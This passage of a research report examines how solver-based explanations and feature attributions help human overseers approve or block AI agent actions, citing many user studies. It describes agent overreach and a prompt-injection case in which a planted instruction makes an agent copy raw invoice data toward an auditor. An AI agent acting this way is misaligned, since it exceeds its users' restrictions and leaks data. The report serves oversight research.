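The remaining answers expressed no preference. After 30 comparisons, people clearly preferred explanations other than the smallest one, so size is a poor measure of what readers want. The study didn't test whether people understood the preferred explanations better or solved puzzles faster with them.

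A manager could reasonably make thirty comparisons to train the program, but learning from preferences carries a risk here that it doesn't carry in Sudoku. A manager who finds conflicts between two rules tiresome might keep choosing {a, R1, f1, f2} over {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4}. The program would then learn to avoid explanations that contain R3, and the manager would stop seeing the deadlock.

### Fewer and larger pieces

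Grouping also makes a core shorter. An engineer can treat several constraints as one unit that the program keeps or removes as a whole. In the refund example, R1, f1 and f2 could form the group "approval is required and missing", R2 and f3 the group "the destination isn't allowed", and R3 and f4 the group "the shop owes this customer payment today". Every MUS then has just two members:

| | Approval is required and missing | The destination isn't allowed |
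|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes to pay | Conflict | Conflict |
| The shop owes payment today | Conflict | Conflict |

This is probably the clearest view of the deadlock for a manager, because it shows all four conflicts at once. But it hides the individual records, so someone who suspects the approval is in an email has to open the group to see f2.

Programs can find the level of detail themselves. Eiter and colleagues' program first divides a puzzle's grid into four regions and ignores what is inside them. It then splits regions, one at a time, until it has enough detail to prove that the puzzle has no solution. For puzzles about whether every cell is reachable, most results resembled the areas the students had marked. For puzzles where the player must visit every cell, the program needed much more detail than the students, and sometimes had to distinguish all the cells in the relevant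 regions.

Sreedharan and colleagues adapt an explanation's detail to what the reader may not know. In their example, rocks block a rover from its goal, but a simplified description omits them, so the trip looks possible. Their program looks for the least information that must be added to the description to show that the task is impossible, in this case the rocks. It then identifies the first necessary subgoal that the rover can't reach. A gate could do something similar for a customer who has never heard of R2 by stating that rule and leaving out the ones that make no difference.

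### Putting the core into words

A language model can turn a core into ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. The largest test of this is *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), in which 131 people without special training planned a family's afternoon. There wasn't enough time for all 19 goals, which included shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the achievable combination with the highest total. The goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, far too many to read.

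The program therefore answered questions about the current plan. If the plan included the match and someone asked why it didn't include dinner, the program looked only at conflicts between dinner and the goals that the plan already met. It answered "why" questions with conflicts and "how" questions with corrections. One group chose questions from a menu and read answers built from fixed templates. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini interpreted typed questions, suggested new ones and worded the answers.

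| | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Found the best combination | 9 | 10 |
| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The people who used the language model rated the explanations as significantly more helpful than those who didn't, but the two groups scored about the same. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust ratings in studies that measure nothing else. Individual scores varied so much that the model's true effect could be anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8. Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.33), but they may simply have been trying harder.

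The language model did make it easier for people to ask questions. People in a pilot study had struggled to come up with any, but in the main experiment, the model had suggested about 62% of the questions that the language-model group asked. An overseer who doesn't know what a solver can compute might need similar help, such as a button labeled "What would have to change?"

Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 questions and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. They didn't measure the accuracy of its answers, because it's hard to define when a summary of many conflicts is correct. A model that receives both MUSes and MCSes, as theirs did, could easily confuse "change any of these" with "change all of these". If it told the manager to fix either f2 or f3, rather than both, the refund would be blocked again.

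A model can also drop a condition. It might summarize {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4} as "gold customers can't get refunds above $200", which reads well but is false, because a manager can approve them. A template avoids this danger because an engineer can check its wording once, before anyone relies on it. But the overconfident sentence about nurse Howard also came from a template, so fixed wording still has to match what the solver has proved.

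The safest arrangement is probably to copy the written rules and the recorded values into the message and let the model write only the sentences that connect them. A program can check that every member of the core is present. Another model could translate the connecting sentences back into logic, as with translated rules, and the solver could search for a case that satisfies the rules but contradicts the message. For the false summary, the solver would quickly find a gold customer with an approved $450 refund to the original card. Like other back-translation checks, this one can miss errors.

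## Do such explanations help an overseer decide better?

A manager can understand exactly why the gate blocked the $450 refund and still make the wrong decision. An explanation helps if the manager stops more harmful actions, refuses fewer useful ones or decides faster, without getting worse in the other two respects. It can also help later by leading the people who maintain the rules to improve them. Researchers have to measure both how many harmful actions an overseer stops and how many useful ones the overseer refuses, because an overseer who refuses everything stops every harmful action.

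No published trial seems to have given overseers unsat cores or correction sets while they approved or overrode an agent's actions. Evaluations of gates often leave out the overseer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), for example, tests the approval step of a gate for robots by drawing the approvals at random. The gate stopped every high-risk request that lacked approval, but random approvals can't show whether a person would have approved the right requests. The nearest evidence comes from planning studies that used MUSes but involved no agent, and from agent studies that used other kinds of information.

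### Conflicts between goals

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could ask why a plan left out a goal with an equal number who couldn't. As in Fouilhé and colleagues' later study, all participants looked for the achievable combination of goals with the most points. The program used the MUSes of the goals to answer questions, for instance that shopping before sports would mean not taking a child to music school.

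Each of the three tasks had 50 participants with explanations and 50 without, who worked for up to 30 minutes. The average score was higher with explanations in all three, but the strength of the evidence varied:

| Task | Minimal conflicts | p-value after 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A family's afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Delivering packages | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
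| A rover on Mars | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Explanations helped clearly in one task, only later in the session in another, and perhaps not at all in the third. The first two results may be somewhat too favorable, because Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question but had no equivalent way to remove unmotivated people from the other group. Participants rated the explanations' helpfulness at about 6 out of 7 in every task, including the rover task.

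Fouilhé and colleagues left out a group without explanations because they considered this question settled. Participants in their language-model group most often asked whether the plan could also include another goal. A manager may likewise care less about the conflict than about whether the refund would go through if they approved it.

These studies support using MUSes to find out which goals can be achieved together, but they don't test whether MUSes help people catch a harmful action. The participants also had two advantages that an overseer lacks: they knew what every goal was worth, and the conflicts they saw were always correct.

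### Eight seconds per action

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows how people approve actions when nobody explains a conflict to them. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

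One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. People in the third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Decided every action (34 people) | Model reviewed first (44) | Wrote rules first (35) |
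|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through.

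The rules themselves caused little of the overreach. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so participants still had to make most decisions during the day. In the group that wrote rules, 148 overreach actions ran. Participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants were prompted 56 times about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times.

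It's unclear why this group approved so much. The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because these participants saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Yan also recruited some of them later, without random assignment, though the gap was similar (25 points) among the 94 people from the original sample.

Yan gave every group the same plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so the study shows the setting in which an explanation would be used but not its effect. The people who decided every action spent about eight seconds on each. A manager could hardly read {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4} in that time, let alone check it, so a core would have to be very short or make the manager slow down. People's own impressions wouldn't reveal a problem, since the three groups reported similar levels of control.

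Explanations might help more earlier, when people write the rules. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate action, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance which actions would come up. Yan suggests showing people sample actions that each rule would send back to them. A solver could generate such samples, including cases where two rules clash, though nobody has tested whether this leads to better rules.

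### What the prompt contains

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what people saw. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then requests permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so a person can spot the problem only by connecting the file's origin with the user's restriction.

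Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. The first interface showed a short description of the action, and the second added the action's exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but highlighted the relevant events and described their combined effect in one sentence, without a verdict.

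| Interface | Harmful actions approved | Useful actions approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The fourth interface is the closest to a core in these approval studies, because it shows a few selected facts beside the rule they may break. Its advantage over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts and the restriction at all. If this carries over to gates, showing the manager R1 and the missing approval may matter more than whether the list is minimal.

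When a violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence compresses these steps too much, and they propose showing the derivation step by step. For a core, that would mean showing the proof as well as its premises.

Half of the actions in the study were harmful, far more than most overseers would see. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and people's error rates stay the same as in the study. People using the organized view would stop about 31 more harmful actions than people using the short description, but they would also refuse about 580 more useful ones and spend roughly 47 more hours. The drop in useful approvals in the study was small enough to be chance, so the 580 could be far too high. Still, the calculation supports showing detailed evidence only for actions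 that a gate has already flagged, because a higher share of those are harmful.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) finds a much larger effect with language models as the approvers. The models reviewed commands from coding agents, and each dangerous task had a safe version that differed only in code outside the command. Without a report of the command's effects, one approver blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. With the report, it blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only 1.0% of the safe versions. People may not use such reports as consistently, but they too can't reliably tell a harmful command from a safe one when the two look identical.

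### When an explanation increases trust in a mistake

An overseer relies too much on an AI system when they follow it even though it is wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures this as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person repeats. Its participants used an AI model to help predict people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

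*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. It estimated the youth price for six participants because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of them noticed.

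The second study compared three types of summary of finished tasks. People recognized a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, which may explain some of this gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable.

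The final interface, which built on the checklist, helped people find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but barely changed their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, but the combination is worrying for anyone who plans to judge explanations by speed or confidence.

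Experiments on AI assistance in general give little reason to expect better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, is a meta-analysis of 106 such experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

An overseer who trusts a gate too much can uphold a wrongful block as well as approve a harmful action. A core could make a wrongful block more convincing, as with the emailed approval that the gate couldn't see. Hossain and colleagues call for a study of whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries. A study of cores would need the same test, with false facts and mistranslated rules mixed among the correct ones.

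### The cost of checking three facts

Explanations may reduce misplaced trust if they make an AI's answers easier to check. Hossain and colleagues rely on this argument, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues set out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). People weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it, so checking becomes worthwhile when an explanation makes an error easy to spot. If the explanation takes as much work to verify as the original problem, they have no reason to use it and may accept the AI's answer anyway.

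The core {R1, R3, f1, f2, f4} contains three facts: the amount is $450, there is no approval, and the customer is a gold customer. Suppose that looking up each fact takes 40 cents' worth of the manager's time, that one of these three is wrong in one case out of twenty, and that missing the error costs the shop $30. Checking the three facts is then worth $1.50 on average and costs $1.20, so the manager should do it. Looking up all five facts in the case would cost $2.00, which is more than the check is worth. The saving grows with the size of the record, and a real case might contain fifty facts.

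The manager can confirm two of the three facts, the amount and the customer's status, at a glance. To confirm the third, that there is no approval, they would have to look everywhere an approval might be, including their colleagues' email. The gate could reduce this work by showing where it searched and when, for example "no approval in the refund system at 2:10 p.m."

If the check shows that all three facts are true, and the rules are correct, the deadlock is real and the manager needs no further evidence of it. If one fact is false, other conflicts may still block the refund, so someone has to correct the fact and run the solver again before overriding the block.

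Long cores lose much of this advantage. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives an example of a minimal conflict with nine constraints, one from the user's question and eight from the underlying problem. All nine are necessary for the conflict, but few people would check them all before deciding.

### Which decisions stand to gain

A manager approving actions from a queue has the least time and may gain the least from an explanation. A correction set such as {f2, f3} could still stop them from approving the refund while leaving the gift card in place. But it would also present the manager's approval as a missing item to supply, when the manager's task is to decide whether the customer should get the refund. A hurried manager could approve it just to complete the list, so the message should separate the required correction from the manager's decision, for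 example "The destination must change. Whether to approve is your decision."

Someone considering whether to override a block has the narrower question of whether the gate is wrong and, if so, where. A core helps because any error must be in one of its members. *From Errors to Proofs* describes a prompt that gives a language model the conflicting constraints and asks it either to correct one that misstates the problem or, if all are right, to leave them alone and report that no solution exists. The paper argues that a model is likely to abandon the second answer if it learns only that the solver found nothing. An override screen could offer the same choice, with "the block is correct" as an ordinary answer and a field for naming the wrong fact or rule, so that an override gives the rule maintainers something to fix.

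Revising rules looks like the most promising use. The people who do it have time, they are trying to find out which requirements can hold together, and a solver can test their changes before anyone depends on them. It is also the use most like Eifler and colleagues' planning tasks. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes two ways to revise conflicting constraints in a staff-planning tool. Users can resolve one MUS at a time until none is left, or start from an MCS and accept all or part of it. In a preliminary experiment, resolving MUSes took only a few rounds, but the experiment didn't compare the two methods. Starting from an MCS is probably quicker, but resolving MUSes one at a time gives a rule writer more chances to notice that R3 should have had an exception.

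Auditors, like the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, judge finished work. For an allowed $450 refund, the abductive explanation {approved, card, confirmed} is a checklist of three records to verify, and a checklist was the best of the formats the researchers tried. An auditor with hundreds of cases could save a lot of time with such lists, but would probably not find more errors, since the final interface made people faster without making them noticeably more accurate. An organization could measure this itself by planting a few false approval records and counting how many its auditors find.

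### What the EU AI Act requires

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that helps decide on loans could.

Under Article 14, providers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to an explanation of the AI system's role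 and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires a solver or a minimal explanation. A core could supply some of the main elements, but an organization would still have to show that its overseers can use it.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the oversight duties, and most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so a company shouldn't assume that this right was postponed too.

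## How do they compare with feature attribution when the decision comes from a learned model?

Instead of writing rules for the gate, the shop could train a classifier on thousands of past refunds that staff had marked as proper or improper, and let it allow or block each new one. An explanation of the classifier's decision can at best describe the model correctly, because there are no written rules for it to match. The usual tools are feature attribution methods, which score each input by how much it contributed to the output. Abductive explanations also work for classifiers, but they can take far more computation than for a list of rules.

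### Asking a verifier whether the verdict can change

A program can explain a neural network's verdict by deletion, as with the refund rules. It frees one input at a time and checks whether the verdict could now change. A neural network verifier usually does this check instead of a general solver such as Z3.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how such a verifier works. It computes a lower bound on the winning class's lead over the other classes across all allowed inputs. If the bound is above zero, no allowed change can alter the verdict. Otherwise, the verifier picks one of the network's ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, and treats the two cases separately. It continues splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that changes the verdict. The number of cases can double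 with each split, so the researchers limit each query to 60 or 300 seconds.

An explanation may also cover only small changes to the freed inputs, for example 8 of a pixel's 255 brightness levels. A similar explanation of a refund might cover amounts within 5% of $450 but not $45,000.

When the verifier's query about an input times out, we don't know whether that input matters. The ordinary method fixes every such input. For a small network that classifies breast tumors from nine measurements, the explanation therefore contains the sixth, seventh and ninth, although the verifier found a changed classification only for the sixth. De Palma and colleagues instead leave such inputs free and mark them as unknown. In the same example, the verifier then finds changed classifications for the sixth, eighth and ninth measurements, and only the seventh remains unknown.

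This version is also faster. On the largest network tested, it cut the time for one color photograph from seven hours to under two hours. The table gives averages for photographs of 1,024 pixels. The first row shows the ordinary method, and the other two show results with unknowns allowed.

| ReLU units | Parameters | Change allowed per pixel | Time per explanation | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
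| 100 | 157,000 | 2/255 | 14 seconds | 204 |
| 24,600 | 218,000 | 8/255 | 19 minutes | 462 |
| 230,000 | 17.2 million | 16/255 | 109 minutes | 733 |

A query took about half a second on the smallest network and 7 seconds on the largest, with one query per pixel and none of the researchers' shortcuts. The last row covers only three photographs.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gains speed by giving up exact answers. It estimates the most each input could reduce the winning class's lead, and frees a whole batch of inputs if their combined effect is too small to change the decision. It adds up the effects because inputs that are harmless one at a time can matter together, like the amount and the approval in the approved $150 refund. On a network that recognizes traffic signs, FAME found an explanation with 322 inputs in 7 seconds, while the best earlier method took 185 seconds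 to find one with 338. On a deeper network for color photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image on this network, and the full procedure freed only 241 of the 1,024 pixels on average.

Large language models are still far out of reach. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in Singh and colleagues' tests, has roughly 7,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table, and that network's developers had trained it to be easy to verify. Text is another obstacle because a word can't be changed by 3%, as a numerical input can. Verifiers can handle some transformers, the type of network behind language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists proofs about vision transformers that took seconds. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) derives guarantees for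 a restricted transformer architecture by approximating it with a simpler machine. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks claims about individual circuits inside a transformer, but its stated aim excludes verifying arbitrary language models from end to end.

### What the weaker versions still guarantee

Researchers have several ways to make these explanations cheaper or shorter, and each gives up something different.

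| Version | What it still guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate bounds, as in FAME | The named inputs fix the verdict, within the allowed changes | Some named inputs may be unnecessary |
| Unknowns marked separately | The same, if the reader counts the unknowns as named | Nobody knows whether the unknowns matter |
| Probabilistic | The verdict holds in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 95% | The remaining cases can go either way |
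| Based on a sample | The verdict holds for every matching case in the sample | Cases outside the sample |
| Based on a simpler model | The verdict of the simpler model holds | Cases where the two models differ |

Marques-Silva presents probabilistic explanations as giving up some rigor to make explanations smaller. This may be a good trade for a customer who wants to know roughly why a refund failed, but it's a poor one for a gate that faces attackers, because an attacker will look for exceptions to the explanation.

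*ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) uses the last approach in the table. It trains a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to imitate the classifier on cases similar to the one in question. It then computes the forest's MUSes and MCSes, just as for a set of rules. The resulting proof is about the forest rather than the original classifier, and the two generally agreed on about 95% of similar cases.

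### How LIME and SHAP assign scores

The two best-known attribution methods need only the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the features' scores.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the players are the n inputs, which form the set N. Input i receives the score

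φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value function v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary. If the inputs are revealed in random order, the score of i is the average change in the expected output when i is revealed. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. There are 2ⁿ sets of inputs, so the SHAP software usually estimates the scores.

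### A score of zero for the input that decides

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that SHAP can mislead people even when it computes the scores exactly. One of their examples is a function of two inputs. In refund terms, a model gives each refund the following score:

| | Gold customer | Other customer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1 | 1 |
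| Not approved | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose a gold customer's refund has approval, so its score is 1. Approval alone guarantees this score, so {approved} is the only abductive explanation. The customer's status is formally irrelevant because it appears in no abductive explanation.

If all four cases are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when only the approval is known, 1.25 when only the gold status is known, and 1 when both are. Revealing the approval first raises the average by 0.25, and revealing it second lowers the average by 0.25, so its SHAP score is 0. Revealing the status first adds 0.5, and revealing it second adds nothing, so its SHAP score is 0.25. An overseer who read these scores would conclude that the approval didn't matter and the customer's status did.

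Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples with smooth functions, so sudden jumps in the output aren't the cause. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant input can even receive the largest score. These proofs show that such models exist, but not how often training produces them.

The example also depends on explaining the exact score rather than the verdict. If the gate allows every refund that scores above zero, either approval or gold status is enough, so {approved} and {gold} are both abductive explanations of the verdict. With the verdict coded as 1 for "allow" and 0 for "block", SHAP gives each input 0.125. Part of the disagreement therefore disappears once both methods explain the same output. But Létoffé and colleagues give another example in which the model chooses among four classes and the deciding input still gets 0. There,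 SHAP's value function requires averaging the class labels 0, 1, 4 and 7 as if they were quantities, which is questionable.

### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that the user has to choose what the case is compared with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a baseline, meaning the reference values that stand in for unknown inputs, is a modeling choice, and that different baselines answer different questions. On this view, a Shapley value reported without its value function is underdetermined. The refund example shows how much the choice matters:

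| Comparison | Approval | Gold status |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four cases | 0 | 0.25 |
| An unapproved refund to another customer | 0.5 | 1 |
| An unapproved refund to a gold customer | −0.5 | 0 |

The third row suits an overseer who asks what the approval changed for this customer. The second row again ranks the irrelevant input first, because the status would have made a large difference without the approval. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this to how people usually explain things to each other, by saying why one thing happened instead of another. A score is easier to interpret if the overseer knows what the alternative is.

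Stating the baseline doesn't remove the problem, though. Baseline scores depend only on cases that mix the actual values with the reference values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) points out that the model's behavior on other cases can change the abductive explanations without changing the scores. For text, a good baseline can also be hard to find. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) tests a classifier that rates the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Two common ways of filling in the missing words tended to misrank "plot" and "but".

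The critics keep Shapley values but replace the value function, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) identifies as the source of the error. In the corrected version, v(S) is 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. Approval then scores 1 and gold status scores 0. An input's corrected score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant.

Létoffé and colleagues describe nuSHAP, a program that estimates these corrected scores. For most models, checking every possible case would take too much computation, so nuSHAP tests for guarantees only within a sample. They compared its top five inputs with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the highest ranks the most weight. The average was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers, 0.37 on one about incomes, and 0 on handwritten digits. They describe the rankings as having essentially no correlation,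 which fits the larger datasets better than the small ones. The iris data have only four inputs, so some overlap is inevitable. Speed is not a major obstacle to using nuSHAP, which took 49 seconds per digit compared with SHAP's 281, although SHAP was faster on several of the smaller datasets. The comparison can't show which ranking is more useful to a person.

*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) describes a simpler score, the share of abductive explanations that contain the input. The approved $150 refund has two, {amount, card, confirmed} and {approved, card, confirmed}. The card and the confirmation would score 100%, and the amount and the approval 50% each. The score is easy to understand, but computing it exactly requires finding every abductive explanation.

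There is also an argument for ordinary attribution that no correction rebuts. The *ASTERYX* paper distinguishes which inputs are sufficient for a verdict from how strongly each one influences it, and an overseer may well want to know how strong each influence is. If a risk score of 0.81 blocks a refund and the limit is 0.80, it helps to know that the amount added 0.4 and the customer's location 0.02. An abductive explanation could contain both inputs without showing that the amount mattered far more.

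### Hundreds of pixels

The explanations in the first table contain between 20% and 72% of a photograph's pixels. No overseer could check 733 pixels, and a single pixel means little. De Palma and colleagues say one such explanation of a handwritten digit is too coarse to be informative. The pixels for which the verifier had found a changed verdict were more useful, because they suggested how the digit could become another.

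Explanations that describe more than a list of fixed inputs are larger still. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) computes them as logical formulas, and a single one can take up hundreds of megabytes. The paper also found that VeriX, an established program for abductive explanations, failed in most image cases on networks with 200 units per layer but did well on medical data. This is encouraging for a refund gate, whose inputs would probably resemble a medical record more than a photograph.

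Some explanations are large because they have to hold even for cases that never occur. A verifier can vary neighboring pixels independently, which produces noise that no camera would record. For refunds, it might check the case of a customer who joined the shop last week and has five years of orders. As with written rules, an engineer can add constraints to exclude such combinations, but has to know what those constraints are.

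SHAP is open to the same objection. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, varying inputs independently creates implausible cases when the inputs are correlated. Accounting for the correlations requires estimating how all the inputs occur together, which is intractable except in special cases. When two inputs always agree, these two approaches can give scores that differ by any factor.

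### What people did with the scores

Researchers have tested LIME and SHAP on people for years, mostly with small classifiers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, included a test in which crowdworkers read how a simple model worked and divided the credit for its output among the inputs. In one story, three men earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved. The workers' answers agreed more closely with SHAP than with LIME or a third method. This supports SHAP as a way of dividing credit, but the workers already understood the model, whereas an overseer reads the scores in order to understand it.

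People tend to say attribution scores help. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), participants found LIME helpful in 86 of 200 cases and SHAP in 82. Without an explanation, they said they understood the prediction in only 7 of 200. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a stricter comparison, giving some people a placebo explanation. Real attributions were only marginally useful to people making decisions, and in some cases led to worse decisions.

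Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues tested whether 46 people with data science experience could predict a model's output (*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, 2023). The model sorted homes into three price classes, and the researchers chose test homes that it had misclassified. After studying three explained examples, participants predicted its output correctly in 35 of 92 attempts, not much better than guessing. After seeing more examples near the boundary between classes, including some of the model's mistakes, they were correct in 54 of 92. The test homes were the same both times, so practice may explain part of the gain. The result still fits Dyer and colleagues' finding that examples on both sides of a rule can help people judge new cases.

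The scores are also easy to misread. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explanation methods in computer security, found that LIME gave tiny weights to every feature of almost all the network traffic it examined. An analyst could conclude that none of the features mattered, when the tiny weights reflected LIME's low confidence.

A larger experiment measured decisions. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHEXAI*, had 371 people judge either credit applicants or whether defendants would reoffend, with about 30 people in each group and 20 decisions per person. This is how often the decisions were correct:

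| | Credit | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| With the model's prediction | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| With the prediction and LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| With the prediction and SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| The model alone | 67.5% | 59.5% |

On the credit task, people given SHAP explanations did better than either the model or people without help, which is unusual. This result didn't carry over to the other task. The reported margins of error, about 2 points, are what 600 independent decisions would give, but 30 people made those decisions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

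*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, 2022) offers a reason why such results vary. Explanations can show people a model's decision boundary, but people need their own knowledge of the task to see where that boundary is wrong. The same should hold for abductive explanations. {amount, location} may explain a block perfectly, but only someone who knows the shop's customers can tell whether location should count.

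No published experiment seems to have compared solver-computed abductive explanations with LIME or SHAP on human readers. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) comes closest. Its participants saw an image, a model's prediction and either attribution scores or a sufficient condition, then predicted the model's output for five altered images. The sufficient conditions came from Anchors, which samples cases and so can't guarantee that a condition is always sufficient. The same design would work for a learned refund gate, using altered refunds instead of images.

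### Which method for which gate

Attribution adds little for a gate with written rules. The solver already has the exact rules, the computation takes little compute, and a score would be less precise than a condition such as "above $200".

Abductive explanations are also the better choice for a small learned gate whose inputs mean something to the reader, such as the amount, the destination and the age of the account. Marques-Silva reports that they are quick to compute for decision trees and took less time to compute than heuristic explanations for random forests. An auditor can verify the facts named in the explanation, just as with written rules. If the overseer wants to know how much each fact contributed, attribution scores can supplement the explanation, as long as the message states the baseline.

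When the gate is a large network that reads text or images, including a language model acting as a judge, only attribution is practical. Its scores are best treated as leads to test. If one sentence of a customer's message gets the highest score, an engineer can remove it and run the gate again. If the verdict changes, the sentence made a difference in this case, provided the change recurs over repeated runs when the gate's answers vary by chance. If the verdict stays the same, the sentence may still matter in combination with others.

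Many gates will probably combine written rules with learned models. For example, a classifier might estimate the risk of fraud, and a written rule might block any refund with a risk above 0.8. A core would then identify the rule and the risk estimate exactly, and only the estimate would need attribution. The message to the overseer should keep the core and the attribution separate, so that the overseer doesn't assume the attribution is as certain as the core.

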